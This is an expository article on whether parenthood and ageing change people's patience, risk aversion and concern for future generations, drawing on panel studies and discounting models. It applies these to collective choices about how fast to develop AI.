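# Parenthood, age and risk attitudes in collective decisions about AI risk

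## Patience, risk aversion and concern for descendants

Economists and psychologists use a few attitudes to describe how people choose among distant or uncertain outcomes. Time preference, or patience, is how a person trades a smaller benefit now against a larger one later. Risk aversion is a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with the same average outcome. Concern for the far future is the weight a person gives to what happens to others, born or unborn, after that person's death. People differ in all three, and some of the differences may vary with age or parenthood. These attitudes are relevant to collective decisions about artificial intelligence because societies must decide how fast to develop a technology that may bring great benefits and may also cause a catastrophe.

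Much of the public argument has been about people without children. In May 2013 a questioner at an investors' conference in California asked the historian Niall Ferguson about the economist John Maynard Keynes's line "In the long run we are all dead." Ferguson suggested that Keynes cared little about later generations because he was gay and childless. He withdrew the remark within days. In *An Unqualified Apology* (2013), he wrote that people without children obviously care about future generations too, and that he had forgotten that Keynes's wife Lydia miscarried. According to *Niall Ferguson was wrong about Keynes* (2013), critics responded that Keynes had published an essay in 1930 called "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren".

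Three years later Andrea Leadsom, a British energy minister, was competing with Theresa May to become Conservative leader and prime minister. She told *The Times* that being a mother gave her "a very real stake" in the country's future. She said that May, who has no children, "possibly has nieces, nephews, lots of people", whereas Leadsom's own children would have children who would be part of what came next. Leadsom then apologised to May (BBC, *Andrea Leadsom apologises to Theresa May over motherhood remark*). In context, her remarks were somewhat less harsh than the headlines suggested. The University of Birmingham's *Andrea Leadsom*, a commentary on the language of the interview, points out that the interviewer had earlier asked for the main difference between the two candidates, so readers took the rest as a comparison, although Leadsom had said that such a comparison would be "really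 horrible".

During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Jean-Marie Le Pen, founder of the National Front, said of Emmanuel Macron, "He talks to us about the future, but he doesn't have children!" The economists Horn and Kiss (2020) quote the line in *Do individuals with children value the future more?* and note that commentators have made the same complaint about Angela Merkel, Mark Rutte, Nicola Sturgeon and several other leaders. The theme was still present in 2024, when Gabriel Attal was prime minister and The Spectator took Marine Le Pen's talk about children as a reminder to voters that neither he nor Macron had any.

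People who argue this way conflate three attitudes that do not always occur together. Leadsom's "stake" is concern for her own descendants. Horn and Kiss cite a newspaper headline about whether childless leaders have "skin in the game", which is closer to a point about risk: a leader whose family will not bear the loss may gamble more freely. Ferguson was talking about an economist's supposed indifference to the long run, which sounds like impatience. The same mother may run up credit-card debt out of impatience, refuse to get on a motorbike out of risk aversion, and pay into her daughter's pension out of concern for her descendants.

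### Patience and discounting

Researchers usually measure patience with choices about money. In a 2017 survey of about 1,000 Hungarian adults, Horn and Kiss asked respondents to choose between 10,000 forints (about €32) today and a larger sum in a month. The larger sum rose or fell depending on each answer, and five questions placed each respondent at one of 32 points. Someone who at the last step still preferred 10,000 forints to a later 16,500 got a patience score of 10,000 divided by 16,500, or about 0.61. Horn and Kiss also asked about sums due in a year or in a year and a month. They based their main measure on those answers because people are drawn to immediate money in a way that is separate from general impatience. They found no general link between patience and having children, but the method is an incomplete test of what Leadsom said because all the money in the questions goes to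 the respondent.

The standard formula for patience is exponential discounting. A benefit that arrives in *t* years has e^(−rt) times the weight it would have today, where *r* is the yearly discount rate and e is about 2.718.

| Yearly discount rate | 25 years away | 50 years away | 74 years away (2100, seen from 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 88% | 78% | 69% |
| 1.5% | 69% | 47% | 33% |
| 3% | 47% | 22% | 11% |

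Doubling the rate squares the remaining share, which is why a gap of a point or two hardly matters for next year and matters enormously for the next century. (Compounding once a year, as most governments do, gives slightly higher figures: 47.5% and 22.8% at fifty years.)

Exponential discounting also guarantees time consistency, which means that a person keeps to an earlier plan if only the date has changed. The relative weight given to benefits at two dates depends only on the gap between them, so a person who now prefers a large benefit in 2060 to a smaller one in 2050 will still prefer it when 2050 comes. Real people are often inconsistent, such as when they plan to start saving next year but then spend the money instead.

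### Risk and curved utility

Researchers often measure risk aversion with lotteries. Horn and Kiss asked respondents how much of 10,000 imaginary forints they would stake on guessing the colour of a ball drawn from a bag of ten black and ten red. A right guess doubled the stake and a wrong one lost it. Respondents end up with 10,000 forints on average whatever they stake, so a strictly risk-averse person should stake nothing. Anyone who stakes even a little presumably enjoys gambling or doesn't take imaginary money seriously, and it is unclear how far either tendency carries over to decisions about pensions or pandemics.

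Large household surveys mostly use a cheaper method, asking people to rate their own willingness to take risks. The German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year, began doing this in 2004, with a scale from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). The question has the advantage of covering risk in general, not just bets on balls drawn from a bag. But the scale has no unit, so nobody can work out from a 7 how large a chance of losing a job, or a life, the respondent would accept for a given gain.

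Economic models need that unit, and they get it from the shape of utility, the welfare that a person draws from consumption. An extra £1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so utility climbs more and more slowly as consumption rises. The most common formula for the curve is

u(c) = c^(1−θ) / (1−θ),

or the natural logarithm of *c* when θ equals 1. Here *c* is consumption and θ (theta) sets how sharply the curve bends. Economists call θ the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and the formula keeps it constant: rich or poor, a person takes the same view of a gamble over a given percentage of what they have.

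Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone will live on £50,000 or £100,000 a year, an average of £75,000. If θ is 0, the curve is a straight line and the person values the toss the same as a sure £75,000. If θ is 1, they value it the same as a sure £70,700. The equivalent sure income falls to £66,700 if θ is 2 and to £58,600 if θ is 5, which is not far above the worse outcome.

A θ above 1 also puts a ceiling on utility, which matters more when the prize is very large. At a θ of 2, utility is −1/c, where c is consumption, so a tenfold rise in consumption yields 90% of the welfare gain that even an unlimited rise could yield. Someone with this utility function has little reason to risk their life for enormous wealth.

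### What a discount rate contains

The same θ turns up in discounting. Governments that weigh public projects over decades often build their discount rate from a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + θg + L

Delta (δ) is the pure discount rate, the yearly rate at which a benefit counts for less only because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at rate *g*, and θg accounts for rising wealth, because an extra pound will do less for people in 2076 if they are richer than people now. *L* is an allowance for catastrophic risk, such as a natural disaster that the project's planners could not include in their plans.

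HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's February guidance, set δ at 0.5%, θ at 1, *g* at 2% and *L* at 1%, which adds up to 3.5%. For effects on health and life it dropped the wealth term and used 1.5%, reasoning that an extra year of life is worth no less to people with higher incomes. In an independent review that June, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) kept δ at 0.5%, raised θ to 1.25, cut *g* to 1.5% and subtracted half a percentage point because the possibility of rare economic disasters is a reason to save more. That gives 1.875%. After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidelines, they settled on 2%, then added 1 percentage point for the riskiness of an ordinary project. The government has since lowered its headline rate to 3%, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

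A θ of 1.25 is easier to understand as a judgement about people. Freeman and Groom calculate that it gives someone with half the income of another 2.4 times the weight. It is odd that the same number also expresses a person's attitude to risk, since somebody might hate gambling and care little about inequality. The formula cannot represent such a person, and many models of AI have the same limitation.

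Only the δ part of a 3% discount rate measures how much less future people matter than people today. If δ is 0.5%, people in 2076 keep 78% of the weight given to people today, rather than the 22% they would keep if δ were the full 3%. Some economists hold that δ should be zero and that fairness between generations is a separate discussion. Freeman and Groom stay with 0.5% but concede that there is little good evidence on what the public prefers.

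Individuals have a further reason to discount future benefits, which is their mortality hazard, or chance of dying in a given year. For someone with a pure discount rate of 0.5% and a constant mortality hazard of 1%, a personal benefit in 2100 keeps 33% of its weight. A benefit to that person's grandchildren in the same year keeps 69%, because they can enjoy it whether or not the grandparent is alive. Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury to leave individual mortality out of the public rate; the older guidance had included an unspecified amount of it in *L*. Comparisons of old and young people must account for mortality separately, because an eighty-year-old and a thirty-year-old with the same pure discount rate may still plan very differently when one is much more likely to die soon.

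### Concern for people who outlive us

In the late 1980s the American economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker built a dynastic model of the family, in which parents count their children's welfare as part of their own. In simplified form, a parent's welfare is

U₀ = v(c₀) + a · n · U₁

where v(c₀) is what the parent gets from their own consumption, *n* is the number of children, U₁ is the welfare of each child and *a* is the weight the parent puts on each (it shrinks as the family grows). Each child's welfare contains that of the grandchildren, theirs contains that of the great-grandchildren, and so a parent who thinks only one generation ahead ends up caring about the whole line. With one child per generation and an *a* of 0.8, the child counts at 80%, the grandchild at 64% and the great-grandchild at 51%. Spread over generations of thirty years, that is a discount rate of about 0.7% a year.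 Patience about next month's money does not enter into it anywhere.

For a childless person, *n* is zero and the sum reduces to v(c₀). The model therefore implies Ferguson's original claim, but only because Barro and Becker assume that people care about the future solely through their own children. That assumption is not evidence for the claim. The model also complicates comparisons between parents and other adults, because people in it choose how many children to have, and those with a larger *a* have more reason to want them. If parents care more about descendants than non-parents do, they may have done so before their first child arrived.

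Psychologists use the wider idea of generativity, which Erik Erikson described in *Childhood and Society* (1950) as an adult's concern for establishing and guiding the next generation. He considered it the central task of middle age. In his account, people usually express it by raising children, but they can also express it through other kinds of care and creative work, and he insisted that merely having children does not make a person generative. Keynes, who wrote about other people's grandchildren, fits this description. Later psychologists developed questionnaires to measure generativity, including the twenty-item Loyola Generativity Scale. If Erikson was right about middle age, some of what looks like an effect of parenthood could be an effect of growing older.

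Political scientists tend to rely on policy questions. Alex Gazmararian, for instance, studied new parents and used their support for action on climate change as the measure. *Time Preference, Parenthood and Policy Preferences*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether such support reflects time preference at all. The parents may just have come to care about particular future people, much as a white man who marries an African American woman may take more interest in civil rights. The post allows that the distinction may not matter for policy or behaviour. That may be true for climate policy, since both motives favour the same measures, but it is harder to accept where a person stands to gain from haste and their descendants would carry much of the risk.

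Patience about money can differ widely from concern for descendants. A person who would give up 10,000 forints today for 10,200 next month sounds fairly patient, but 2% a month is about 27% a year. At that rate, a benefit in 2100 would keep roughly one part in 43 million of its weight. This does not mean that the person is indifferent to whether anyone is alive in 2100. They may have a bill to pay this month or doubt that the later money will ever come, and neither reason has any bearing on how much the lives of later people matter. Equally, someone who has saved carefully for a thirty-year retirement may not much mind what happens after their death.

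### The choice about AI

Faster development of AI may bring cures and economic growth sooner, but it may also raise the probability of a catastrophe by leaving less time to make the systems safe. Delay matters more to people who are impatient, and also to people who are older, since a treatment that arrives in 2050 can't help someone who dies in 2045. Yet impatient people also give less weight to the decades of extra growth that a successful AI would bring. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, presents a model in which a higher rate of time preference has both of these opposing effects. In the same model, a risk-aversion parameter θ above 1 leaves a planner with very little tolerance for extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Concern for the far future adds the interests of everyone who would live later if things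 went well but would never live if they went badly. A person's acceptable risk is the highest probability of AI catastrophe at which that person would still gain, by their own values, from launching the AI. It depends on all of these factors together. If becoming a parent changes any of them, the change should show up in surveys that question the same people before and after their first child.

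## Studies that follow people before and after a first child

A simple comparison of parents with childless people is an unreliable way to measure the effect of parenthood. In the German Socio-Economic Panel, parents of working age rated their willingness to take risks at 4.46 out of 10 on average, and childless people rated theirs at 5.04, as Görlitz and Tamm report in *Parenthood and Risk Preferences* (2015). But the parents were older, and willingness to take risks generally falls with age. Women also gave about 58% of the parents' answers, compared with 44% of the childless people's, and women give lower ratings than men whether or not they have children. Cautious people may also be more likely to start a family.

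Görlitz and Tamm therefore compared each person with the same person in other years. In simplified form, their model is

y_it = α_i + β_k + γX_it + ε_it

where y_it is the rating that person *i* gave in year *t* and α_i is that person's own usual level, which economists call a fixed effect. β_k is the shift that goes with being *k* years past a first birth (*k* is negative before it). X_it stands for age, the calendar year and the arrival of a second child, and ε_it is noise. Suppose one woman answers 7 every year until her first child and 6 afterwards, while another answers 3 throughout. The first contributes a fall of one point and the second contributes no fall, although she is the more cautious of the two. Upbringing, temperament and everything else that stays the same about a person drop out of the comparison.

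Comparing the same people before and after a birth does not remove the effects of other things that change at about the same time. Many people find a steady partner, a permanent job or a bigger flat shortly before a first child, and any of these could make them more careful. Income often falls when a parent stops working, and a household with little to spare may avoid gambles for that reason alone, but the model does not include income. Anticipation is also a problem, because a couple who have been planning a baby for two years may already think like parents by the "before" interview.

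### Caution around a first birth

Participants in the German panel rated their willingness to take risks in seven of the years between 2004 and 2012. The sample covers about 29,000 people, of whom 1,243 had their first child in that period. The table gives Görlitz and Tamm's estimates of the shifts, in points on the 0 to 10 scale. Estimates in parentheses are not statistically different from zero at the 10% level.

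| Time relative to first birth | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before | (−0.11) | (−0.15) |
| Two years before | −0.25 | −0.32 |
| One year before | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| First year after | −0.60 | −0.36 |
| Child aged 1 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Child aged 5 | −0.53 | −0.30 |
| Child aged 10 to 12 | −0.38 | (−0.29) |
| Child aged 13 to 15 | (−0.25) | (−0.18) |
| Child over 18 | (−0.08) | (−0.16) |

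The largest fall for women, 0.60 points, is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), and the largest for men is about a fifth. The average man in the panel rates himself 0.87 points above the average woman, so the largest fall for women is roughly two-thirds of that gap. Statistical tests found no reliable difference between the size of the fall in women and in men.

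More than half of the women's fall had already happened in the year before the birth. The decline two years before is too early for pregnancy to explain. Marriage doesn't seem to explain it either. When Görlitz and Tamm added marital status to the model, the shifts around the birth stayed the same and marriage had no significant effect. The decline could also come from anticipating the child, from other parts of settling down, or from people becoming more cautious and deciding to have a child as a result. Panel data of this kind can't separate these explanations.

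A second child has no significant further effect (the estimates are +0.11 for women and zero for men). This fits better with a change that comes from becoming a parent than with caution that comes from having someone depend on you, because a second dependant might then be expected to make people somewhat more cautious.

The evidence for the later fading is weaker than the evidence for the initial fall. The panel covers only eight years, so nobody in it answered the question both before a first birth and when that child was a teenager. The estimates for older children link different families, some seen when the child was small and others seen ten years later, and the uncertainty grows with each link. Among men, the estimate hardly changes between the child's age 5 and ages 10 to 12, and it loses statistical significance mainly because it becomes less precise. Among women, the estimate returns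 more clearly towards zero.

The journal version, *Parenthood, risk attitudes and risky behavior* (Görlitz and Tamm, 2020), also examined behaviour and found that risk taking in the labour market did not change with parenthood. *Personal life events and individual risk preferences* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2022) gives the risk of injury at work and variation in earnings as examples of such risks. People may be slow to change jobs because of a change in attitude that lasts a few years. Or new parents may be thinking of physical risks, such as motorbikes and ladders, rather than their careers when they rate themselves. Either way, a fall of half a point on the scale has not predicted large decisions well.

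The fall has also been found outside Germany. Bokern and colleagues describe a 2019 study of an Australian household panel, in which Kettlewell found greater risk aversion shortly after a first birth and no difference later.

### Choices with real money

Bokern and colleagues' own results point the other way. In May and June 2020 they ran a two-round online study of Dutch workers. About 12% of those invited, 4,282 people, completed both rounds. Participants chose between a safer and a riskier lottery 50 times, in five lists of ten, and the researchers used the number of safe choices to measure risk aversion. One in five participants was paid according to one randomly drawn decision, receiving €78 on average. The researchers then linked the answers to government registers, which showed who had married, divorced, lost a job or had a first child since 2014.

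People who had become parents in the previous one, three or five years made fewer safe choices with money at stake than people without children, and none of the three results is likely to be due to chance. Bokern and colleagues also asked people to rate themselves on the 0 to 10 scale. Those who had become parents in the past three or five years again came out as less risk-averse than the childless, though the three-year result is weak, and the one-year comparison showed no difference. The type of question therefore cannot fully explain why new parents made fewer safe choices.

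The more likely explanation is that the Dutch study compares new parents with other people, not with themselves before they had children. The registers follow people through time, but the study measured risk attitudes only in those few weeks of 2020. If bolder Dutch workers are more likely to start families, new parents will look bold even when each of them has become a little more careful. Bokern and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that few participants had experienced any one event. The German result is better evidence on whether people change. The Dutch study does give a reason for caution about how risk attitudes are measured, since the correlation between self-ratings and lottery choices was only 0.29.

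*Female babies and risk-aversion* (Pogrebna, Oswald and Haig, 2018) comes closer to an experiment. It relies on the fact that parents usually learn their baby's sex at a scan around week 20 of pregnancy. A baby's sex is close to random, so parents expecting daughters should otherwise be similar to parents expecting sons, for example in income and marital status. The researchers questioned 95 British parents before the scan, after it and after the birth, using a list of lottery choices that gives a risk-aversion score from 0 to 10.

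| Average risk-aversion score | Before the scan | After the scan | After the birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents of sons (46) | 3.83 | 3.33 | 3.41 |
| Parents of daughters (49) | 4.10 | 5.65 | 5.33 |

Fathers changed in much the same way as mothers, which makes a purely hormonal explanation unlikely. A separate comparison of 526 parents in Britain and Ukraine showed a similar gap. Ukrainian mothers of daughters scored 7.40, and mothers of sons scored 3.27.

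These effects are so large that they are hard to believe. After the scan, the two groups of British parents were more than three standard deviations apart, whereas the German fall was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The baby's sex alone accounted for 37% of the variation in scores among the 526 parents, while age, sex, income, education, family status and several other characteristics together accounted for about 10% of the variation in lottery choices in the Dutch study. Only 34% to 37% of the parents approached took part, and there was no long follow-up. Many of the participants were not paid for their choices, although Pogrebna and colleagues found no difference between paid and unpaid answers. The sex of a first-born also had no effect once there was a younger child, which suggests a passing reaction to news rather than a lasting change of character.

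Evidence from China offers partial support. *Risk Aversion and Son Preference* (Chew, Yi and colleagues, 2017) compared twins who had children and found that parents with sons were more willing to take risks than parents with daughters. The researchers attribute this to sons serving as insurance for old age in patriarchal societies. That explanation has little to do with protectiveness towards girls, and it may not apply to the British parents, who lived in Sheffield.

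Even if the hospital result is right, it is about the difference between having a daughter and having a son, so it doesn't show whether becoming a parent changes risk attitudes. The first interview took place in weeks 11 to 19 of pregnancy, when any general shift towards caution should already have been well under way. The average score across all 95 parents rose from about 4.0 before the scan to 4.4 after the birth, but the study had no comparison group of people who weren't expecting a child.

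### Climate opinions before and after a birth

*Valuing the Future* (Gazmararian, 2024) is the most direct test of whether parenthood also changes concern for the future. It used a panel of 9,500 American adults interviewed in 2010, 2012 and 2014, of whom 187 became parents during those years. Gazmararian measured this concern by support for climate action, whose costs come early and whose benefits mostly come late. Respondents picked one of five statements, and he counted the two that called for action as support. About 54% of answers were one of those two.

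Gazmararian's method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in opinion instead of levels. If support rose by 6 points among new parents and by 2 points among similar people who had no new child, the estimated effect of parenthood would be 4 points. He matched respondents on age, education, income, employment, marital status, religion, party and several other characteristics. The method assumes that without the child, new parents' opinions would have changed as much as those of their matches.

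Support for climate action rose by 4.3 percentage points more among new parents than among their matches (Gazmararian gives a range of 2.6 to 6.1). In a group of 187, 4.3 points is about eight people. Regressions without matching gave about 3 to 4 points. The effect was present in the first two years after the child arrived and smaller after two to four years. But the later estimate depends on the 105 people who had become parents by 2012, too few to show whether the effect fades.

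Gazmararian also ran a placebo test to check whether people who had a child between 2012 and 2014 were already moving towards climate action before 2012, which would point to a cause other than the child. The estimate was −2 points, with a standard error of 3, according to the online appendix to *Valuing the Future*. This makes a large earlier rise unlikely, but a rise of nearly 4 points would still be compatible with the data. Gazmararian argues that a hidden factor would have to be more than three times as strong as marriage to overturn the result. However, marriage hardly predicted changes in climate opinion in this panel, so that threshold is lower than it sounds.

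Some of the 187 people counted as new parents may not have just had a first child. The average age in the panel was about 56, and the survey asked whether respondents were the parent or guardian of any children under 18. A 60-year-old with two grown-up daughters was therefore put in the same category as someone who had never had children, and a grandmother who became a grandchild's guardian could count as a new parent. Gazmararian considers one version of this problem, births more than 18 years apart, and judges it rare. Such errors would probably make a real effect look smaller rather than create a false one.

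Greater caution could produce the same result, since climate change is a risk. Gazmararian replies that in a separate survey, people who were more averse to risk were less willing to pay for climate policy. New parents also became more supportive of gun control, which he interprets as concern about the schools their babies would later attend. Ordinary protectiveness could explain that finding at least as well as a longer view of the future. Their opinions on immigration did not change, so they probably had not just become more liberal.

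The panel contained no direct question about valuing the future, so Gazmararian ran two survey experiments. In 2023 he asked 2,006 American adults how willing they were to give up something beneficial today so that the next generation would be better off. Half of them first read a short instruction to think about their children, or to imagine having some. Their willingness was 0.17 standard deviations higher than that of the other half, and their willingness to pay higher taxes to fight climate change was 0.11 higher. In 2024 he recruited 1,269 parents and had half of them write about their hopes for their children. He then asked how willing the parents were to give something up for a greater benefit later, without mentioning future generations. Willingness was 0.11 standard deviations higher among those who had written about their hopes. Their support for climate policy was only 0.07 higher,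 a difference that was marginally significant, and only when he included control variables.

Thinking about children can change what people say about the future, at least for a few minutes, but these experiments don't show whether having a child does so for years. Parents presumably think about their children most days without being prompted, and the first experiment asked childless people to imagine having children. If imagining them is enough to change an answer, a politician's speech could have the same effect, and actual parenthood would be less important than Leadsom supposed. The experiments also don't separate patience from concern for others, because Gazmararian defines a time horizon as including both.

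### Why the British and New Zealand panels disagree

British researchers had tested much the same idea seven years earlier. They called it the legacy hypothesis, the idea that parents care more about the environment because they will leave it to their children. *The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour* (Thomas, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) followed 18,176 people, 740 of whom had a first child, between 2009–10 and 2012–13. The study examined three attitudes to a green lifestyle and eleven habits, such as taking the bus, turning off the tap while brushing teeth and putting on a jumper instead of turning on the heating.

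Thomas and colleagues repeated the fourteen tests for four groups: everyone with a new baby, first-time parents, first-time parents who had already been concerned about the environment, and first-time mothers. About three of these 56 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they used a stricter one. Among first-time parents, one change passed the stricter threshold, and it was towards less green behaviour. These parents switched off unused lights slightly less often, though the researchers suggest that some of the lights may have been night lights. The 441 first-time parents who had already been concerned about the environment showed a very small increase in their desire to live more greenly, but no matching change in habits.

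The most obvious reason for the conflict with Gazmararian is that the studies measured different outcomes. He asked for opinions about what should be done, and a tired parent can easily agree that action is necessary. The British study measured habits that require parents to give up time and comfort when they have little of either. Someone may turn up the heating for a baby and vote for a carbon tax in the same week, and the vote is better evidence of how much they value the next century. Thomas and colleagues note that parenthood might affect political participation instead of household behaviour.

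The British panel had four times as many first-time parents as the American study, and its null result on the wish to live more greenly is fairly precise. The data are consistent with a rise of at most about 0.06 on a three-point scale. Gazmararian suggests, correctly, that his small number of new parents made an effect harder to detect. A small sample also means that only large estimates reach significance, so significant estimates tend to be too large. The true American effect could well be below 4.3 points.

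Subgroups explain less of the difference between the British and American results. In Britain the one positive change was among people who already cared about the environment. Gazmararian found no difference between climate sceptics and believers, but his sample of 187 new parents was probably too small to detect one. It is also unclear how much is due to country, since nobody asked new parents in both places the same question. Climate change was a more partisan issue in America, but that should have made opinions there harder to shift.

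A third panel helps reconcile the two. In *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020) analysed data from 23,027 New Zealanders interviewed between 2009 and 2015. (Milfont and Poortinga had also worked on the British study.) Their main analysis, registered in advance, found no change after a birth in any of six measures, which covered belief in climate change and willingness to make sacrifices for the environment. At reviewers' suggestion, they then analysed the roughly 400 first births separately. First-time parents' belief that climate change is real rose by 0.09 standard deviations, but Milfont and colleagues discounted this because it was not statistically significant after correction for testing twelve estimates.

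Gazmararian's 4.3 points, converted to the same unit, also come to about 0.09 standard deviations. His question mixes belief in climate change with support for action, so the New Zealand item is the closest match in either of the other panels, though not an identical one. The American and New Zealand results may therefore reflect the same small shift, which Gazmararian reported as a finding and the New Zealand researchers set aside as probable noise. Both results are weak, but because they agree, they are stronger evidence together than either is alone. They still concern only opinions about the climate, and New Zealand's first-time parents showed no reliable increase in their willingness to give anything up.

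The evidence for greater concern about the future is mixed, and the changes found are small and limited to what people say. The rise in caution is better established, though it is modest and, for most people, probably temporary. This raises the question of which stage of life should count in a collective decision. None of these panel studies directly tested whether a first child makes people more patient, or more concerned for later generations in general. Milfont and colleagues point out that long-running surveys have lacked a measure of the wish to leave a legacy, so it remains an assumption that having a child leads people to care about posterity.

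## How patience and risk taking differ by age

Having a first child is only one of the changes that come with age. Researchers have far more data on ageing than on first births, but they also have many conflicting theories about ageing.

One theory is that older people should be less patient about delayed rewards because they are more likely to die before collecting them. In a rich country, the mortality rate at 80 is roughly 5% a year. Even if it never rose, an 80-year-old would have a 39% chance of dying before collecting a reward due in ten years, compared with 1–2% for a 30-year-old.

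Psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory also starts from the fact that people have less time left as they age, but it concerns their goals. Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023) explain in *Older Age Is Associated with Temporal Discounting of Time Use* that people who see less time ahead put emotionally meaningful goals before goals for the future, because they can achieve the meaningful ones in the present. Psychologists usually take this to imply that as people age, they take fewer risks, discount the future more steeply (are less patient) and become more altruistic.

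Other theories imply that patience grows with age. Years seem to pass faster as people get older, so a wait may feel shorter. Older people may feel closer to their future selves. The brain's dopamine system, which responds to rewards, weakens with age, which could make immediate rewards less tempting. *Aging and Economic Preferences* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected sixteen such theories. The table lists seven, with a dash where a theory makes no prediction.

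| Theory | Risk taking with age | Patience with age | Altruism with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | – | Highest in middle age | – |
| Socioemotional selectivity | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Weaker dopamine response | Falls | Rises | – |
| Time seems to pass faster | – | Rises | – |
| Closer to one's future self | – | Rises | – |
| Accumulated wealth and social ties | Falls | – | Rises |
| Psychosocial development | – | – | Highest in middle age |

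In this version of the mortality theory, young adults are impatient too. Patience is a better test of which theory is right than risk taking, because nearly all the theories predict that risk taking declines with age.

### Age, birth year and calendar year

It is surprisingly hard to establish that ageing changes anybody. Suppose a survey asks people born in 1964 and people born in 1984 to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and repeats the question ten years later. These are the invented averages:

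| | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1964 | 5.0 (aged 50) | 4.5 (aged 60) |
| Born 1984 | 6.0 (aged 30) | 5.5 (aged 40) |

One explanation is that people become half a point more cautious with every decade of age, and that neither birth year nor calendar year matters. But all four numbers fit equally well if age has no effect, people born in 1984 are permanently a point bolder than people born in 1964, and something made everyone half a point more cautious between 2014 and 2024.

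Age is always the calendar year minus the birth year, so any steady effect of age is the same as a steady effect of calendar year combined with an opposite effect of birth year. Interviewing more people would not separate these effects. Researchers have to assume something about one of the three before they can estimate the others.

Effects of birth year and calendar year are also plausible. In *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2015) cite evidence that Americans who lived through the Great Depression were less willing to take financial risks than those who did not. Some of the same researchers had found that Germans became more optimistic about the economy after their football team did unexpectedly well in the 2006 World Cup.

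### Self-ratings in the Dutch and German panels

Dohmen and colleagues assumed that the calendar year affects risk attitudes only through the state of the economy, which they measured by growth in national output. Because growth fluctuates while age rises steadily, a statistical model can separate their effects. They then estimated a separate effect for each age and each birth year.

The data included about 121,000 answers to the German panel's 0 to 10 question, from six years between 2004 and 2011, and about 35,000 sets of answers from a Dutch household survey that ran every year from 1993 to 2011. The Dutch measure combined six statements about money, such as "I want to be certain that my investments are safe."

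Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying the effect of age on willingness to take risks*, found that willingness to take risks fell by 0.024 standard deviations per year of age in the Netherlands and 0.022 in Germany. The fall was steady until about 65 and slower after that. Over ten years it comes to 0.23 standard deviations, which is about half the gap between men and women and about as large as the fall among German women around a first birth. Dohmen and colleagues calculate, from earlier work on how risk attitudes relate to behaviour, that a society whose median age rose by ten years would have 2.5% less investment in shares and about 6% less self-employment.

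The result depends on the assumption about the economy. If Germans had been growing steadily more cautious for reasons unrelated to economic growth, the model would have counted that drift as ageing. Dohmen and colleagues therefore also tried the reverse, giving every survey year its own effect and letting birth year matter only through inflation when the person was 18. Willingness to take risks still declined with age. To get both results without an effect of ageing, each generation would have to be more willing to take risks than the one before, while people of all ages grew more cautious each year, as in the second explanation of the invented survey. That is possible, but ageing is the simpler explanation.

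They also used a separate German survey, which asked how often people consider the future one, five and ten years ahead, to check whether shorter planning horizons explained the age pattern. Accounting for the answers made almost no difference to the pattern. Planning horizons also hardly changed with age before 60, which is a problem for any theory that attributes the whole decline to how much time people have left.

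In a later study of the German panel, *Changes in risk attitudes vary across domains throughout the life course*, Murray, Neyse and Schröder (2023) analysed people's reported willingness to take risks in different parts of life. With age, people became less willing to take risks with their finances, work and leisure, but their willingness to take risks with their health or in trusting others hardly changed. The decline for leisure happened almost entirely between the ages of 20 and 50.

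Murray and colleagues also found little change on the general question, with answers dipping slightly up to age 40, staying level, and rising slightly again from 60. This conflicts with the steady fall that Dohmen and colleagues reported from the same panel. Both teams replaced calendar effects with economic or similar proxies, so the disagreement presumably comes from the choice of proxy, the years covered or the shape of the fitted curve. A finding that changes with such choices is not very secure. The decline in financial risk taking is more secure because it also appears in the Dutch statements about investments. Murray and colleagues calculate that ten years of ageing would cut investment in shares by 2.8% through its effect on financial risk attitudes, but by only 0.04% if they used the general question.

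Evidence from other countries mostly supports a decline, but a smaller one. *Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* (2023) combined 26 samples from 19 countries, with about 188,000 people who had rated their willingness to take risks at least three times. That willingness fell with age, both in general and in particular domains such as health, but the size of the fall varied widely across samples. According to the project's website, the average fall per decade was about 0.08 standard deviations for general risk and 0.11 for financial risk, between a third and a half of the figure from Dohmen and colleagues. The models behind these averages adjusted for gender but not for birth year or the state of the economy, which may explain part of the gap.

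### What people choose in money tasks

Most of the age difference disappears when people make choices instead of rating themselves. Bagaïni and colleagues pooled the published experiments in which adults of different ages made decisions about money. The experiments tested risk taking, patience and altruism. The altruism tests included the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger.

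| Attitude | People | Correlation with age | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 39,832 | −0.02 | −0.06 to 0.02 |
| Discounting | 115,496 | −0.04 | −0.07 to −0.01 |
| Altruism | 2,997 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |

A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and squaring the correlation with age gives the share of the variation between people that is associated with age. For discounting, that share is less than 0.2%. The correlation is negative, so older people discounted slightly less, meaning they were slightly more patient.

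Bagaïni and colleagues treated 0.1 as the smallest correlation that matters in practice and judged the effects of age on risk taking, discounting and altruism to be trivial. Their tests support this for risk taking and discounting but not for altruism, where the estimate is just above the threshold and the true figure could be twice as large. But there were only 28 results on altruism, and there were signs that journals had been more willing to publish positive ones, so it is still unclear whether older people are noticeably more generous.

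The first study of age and patience, in 1994, found a correlation of −0.72 between age and impatience, which would make age one of the strongest known predictors of patience. The next, a 2002 study of the Tsimane' people of the Bolivian rainforest, found +0.30, meaning that older people were less patient. The pooled estimate has been close to zero since then.

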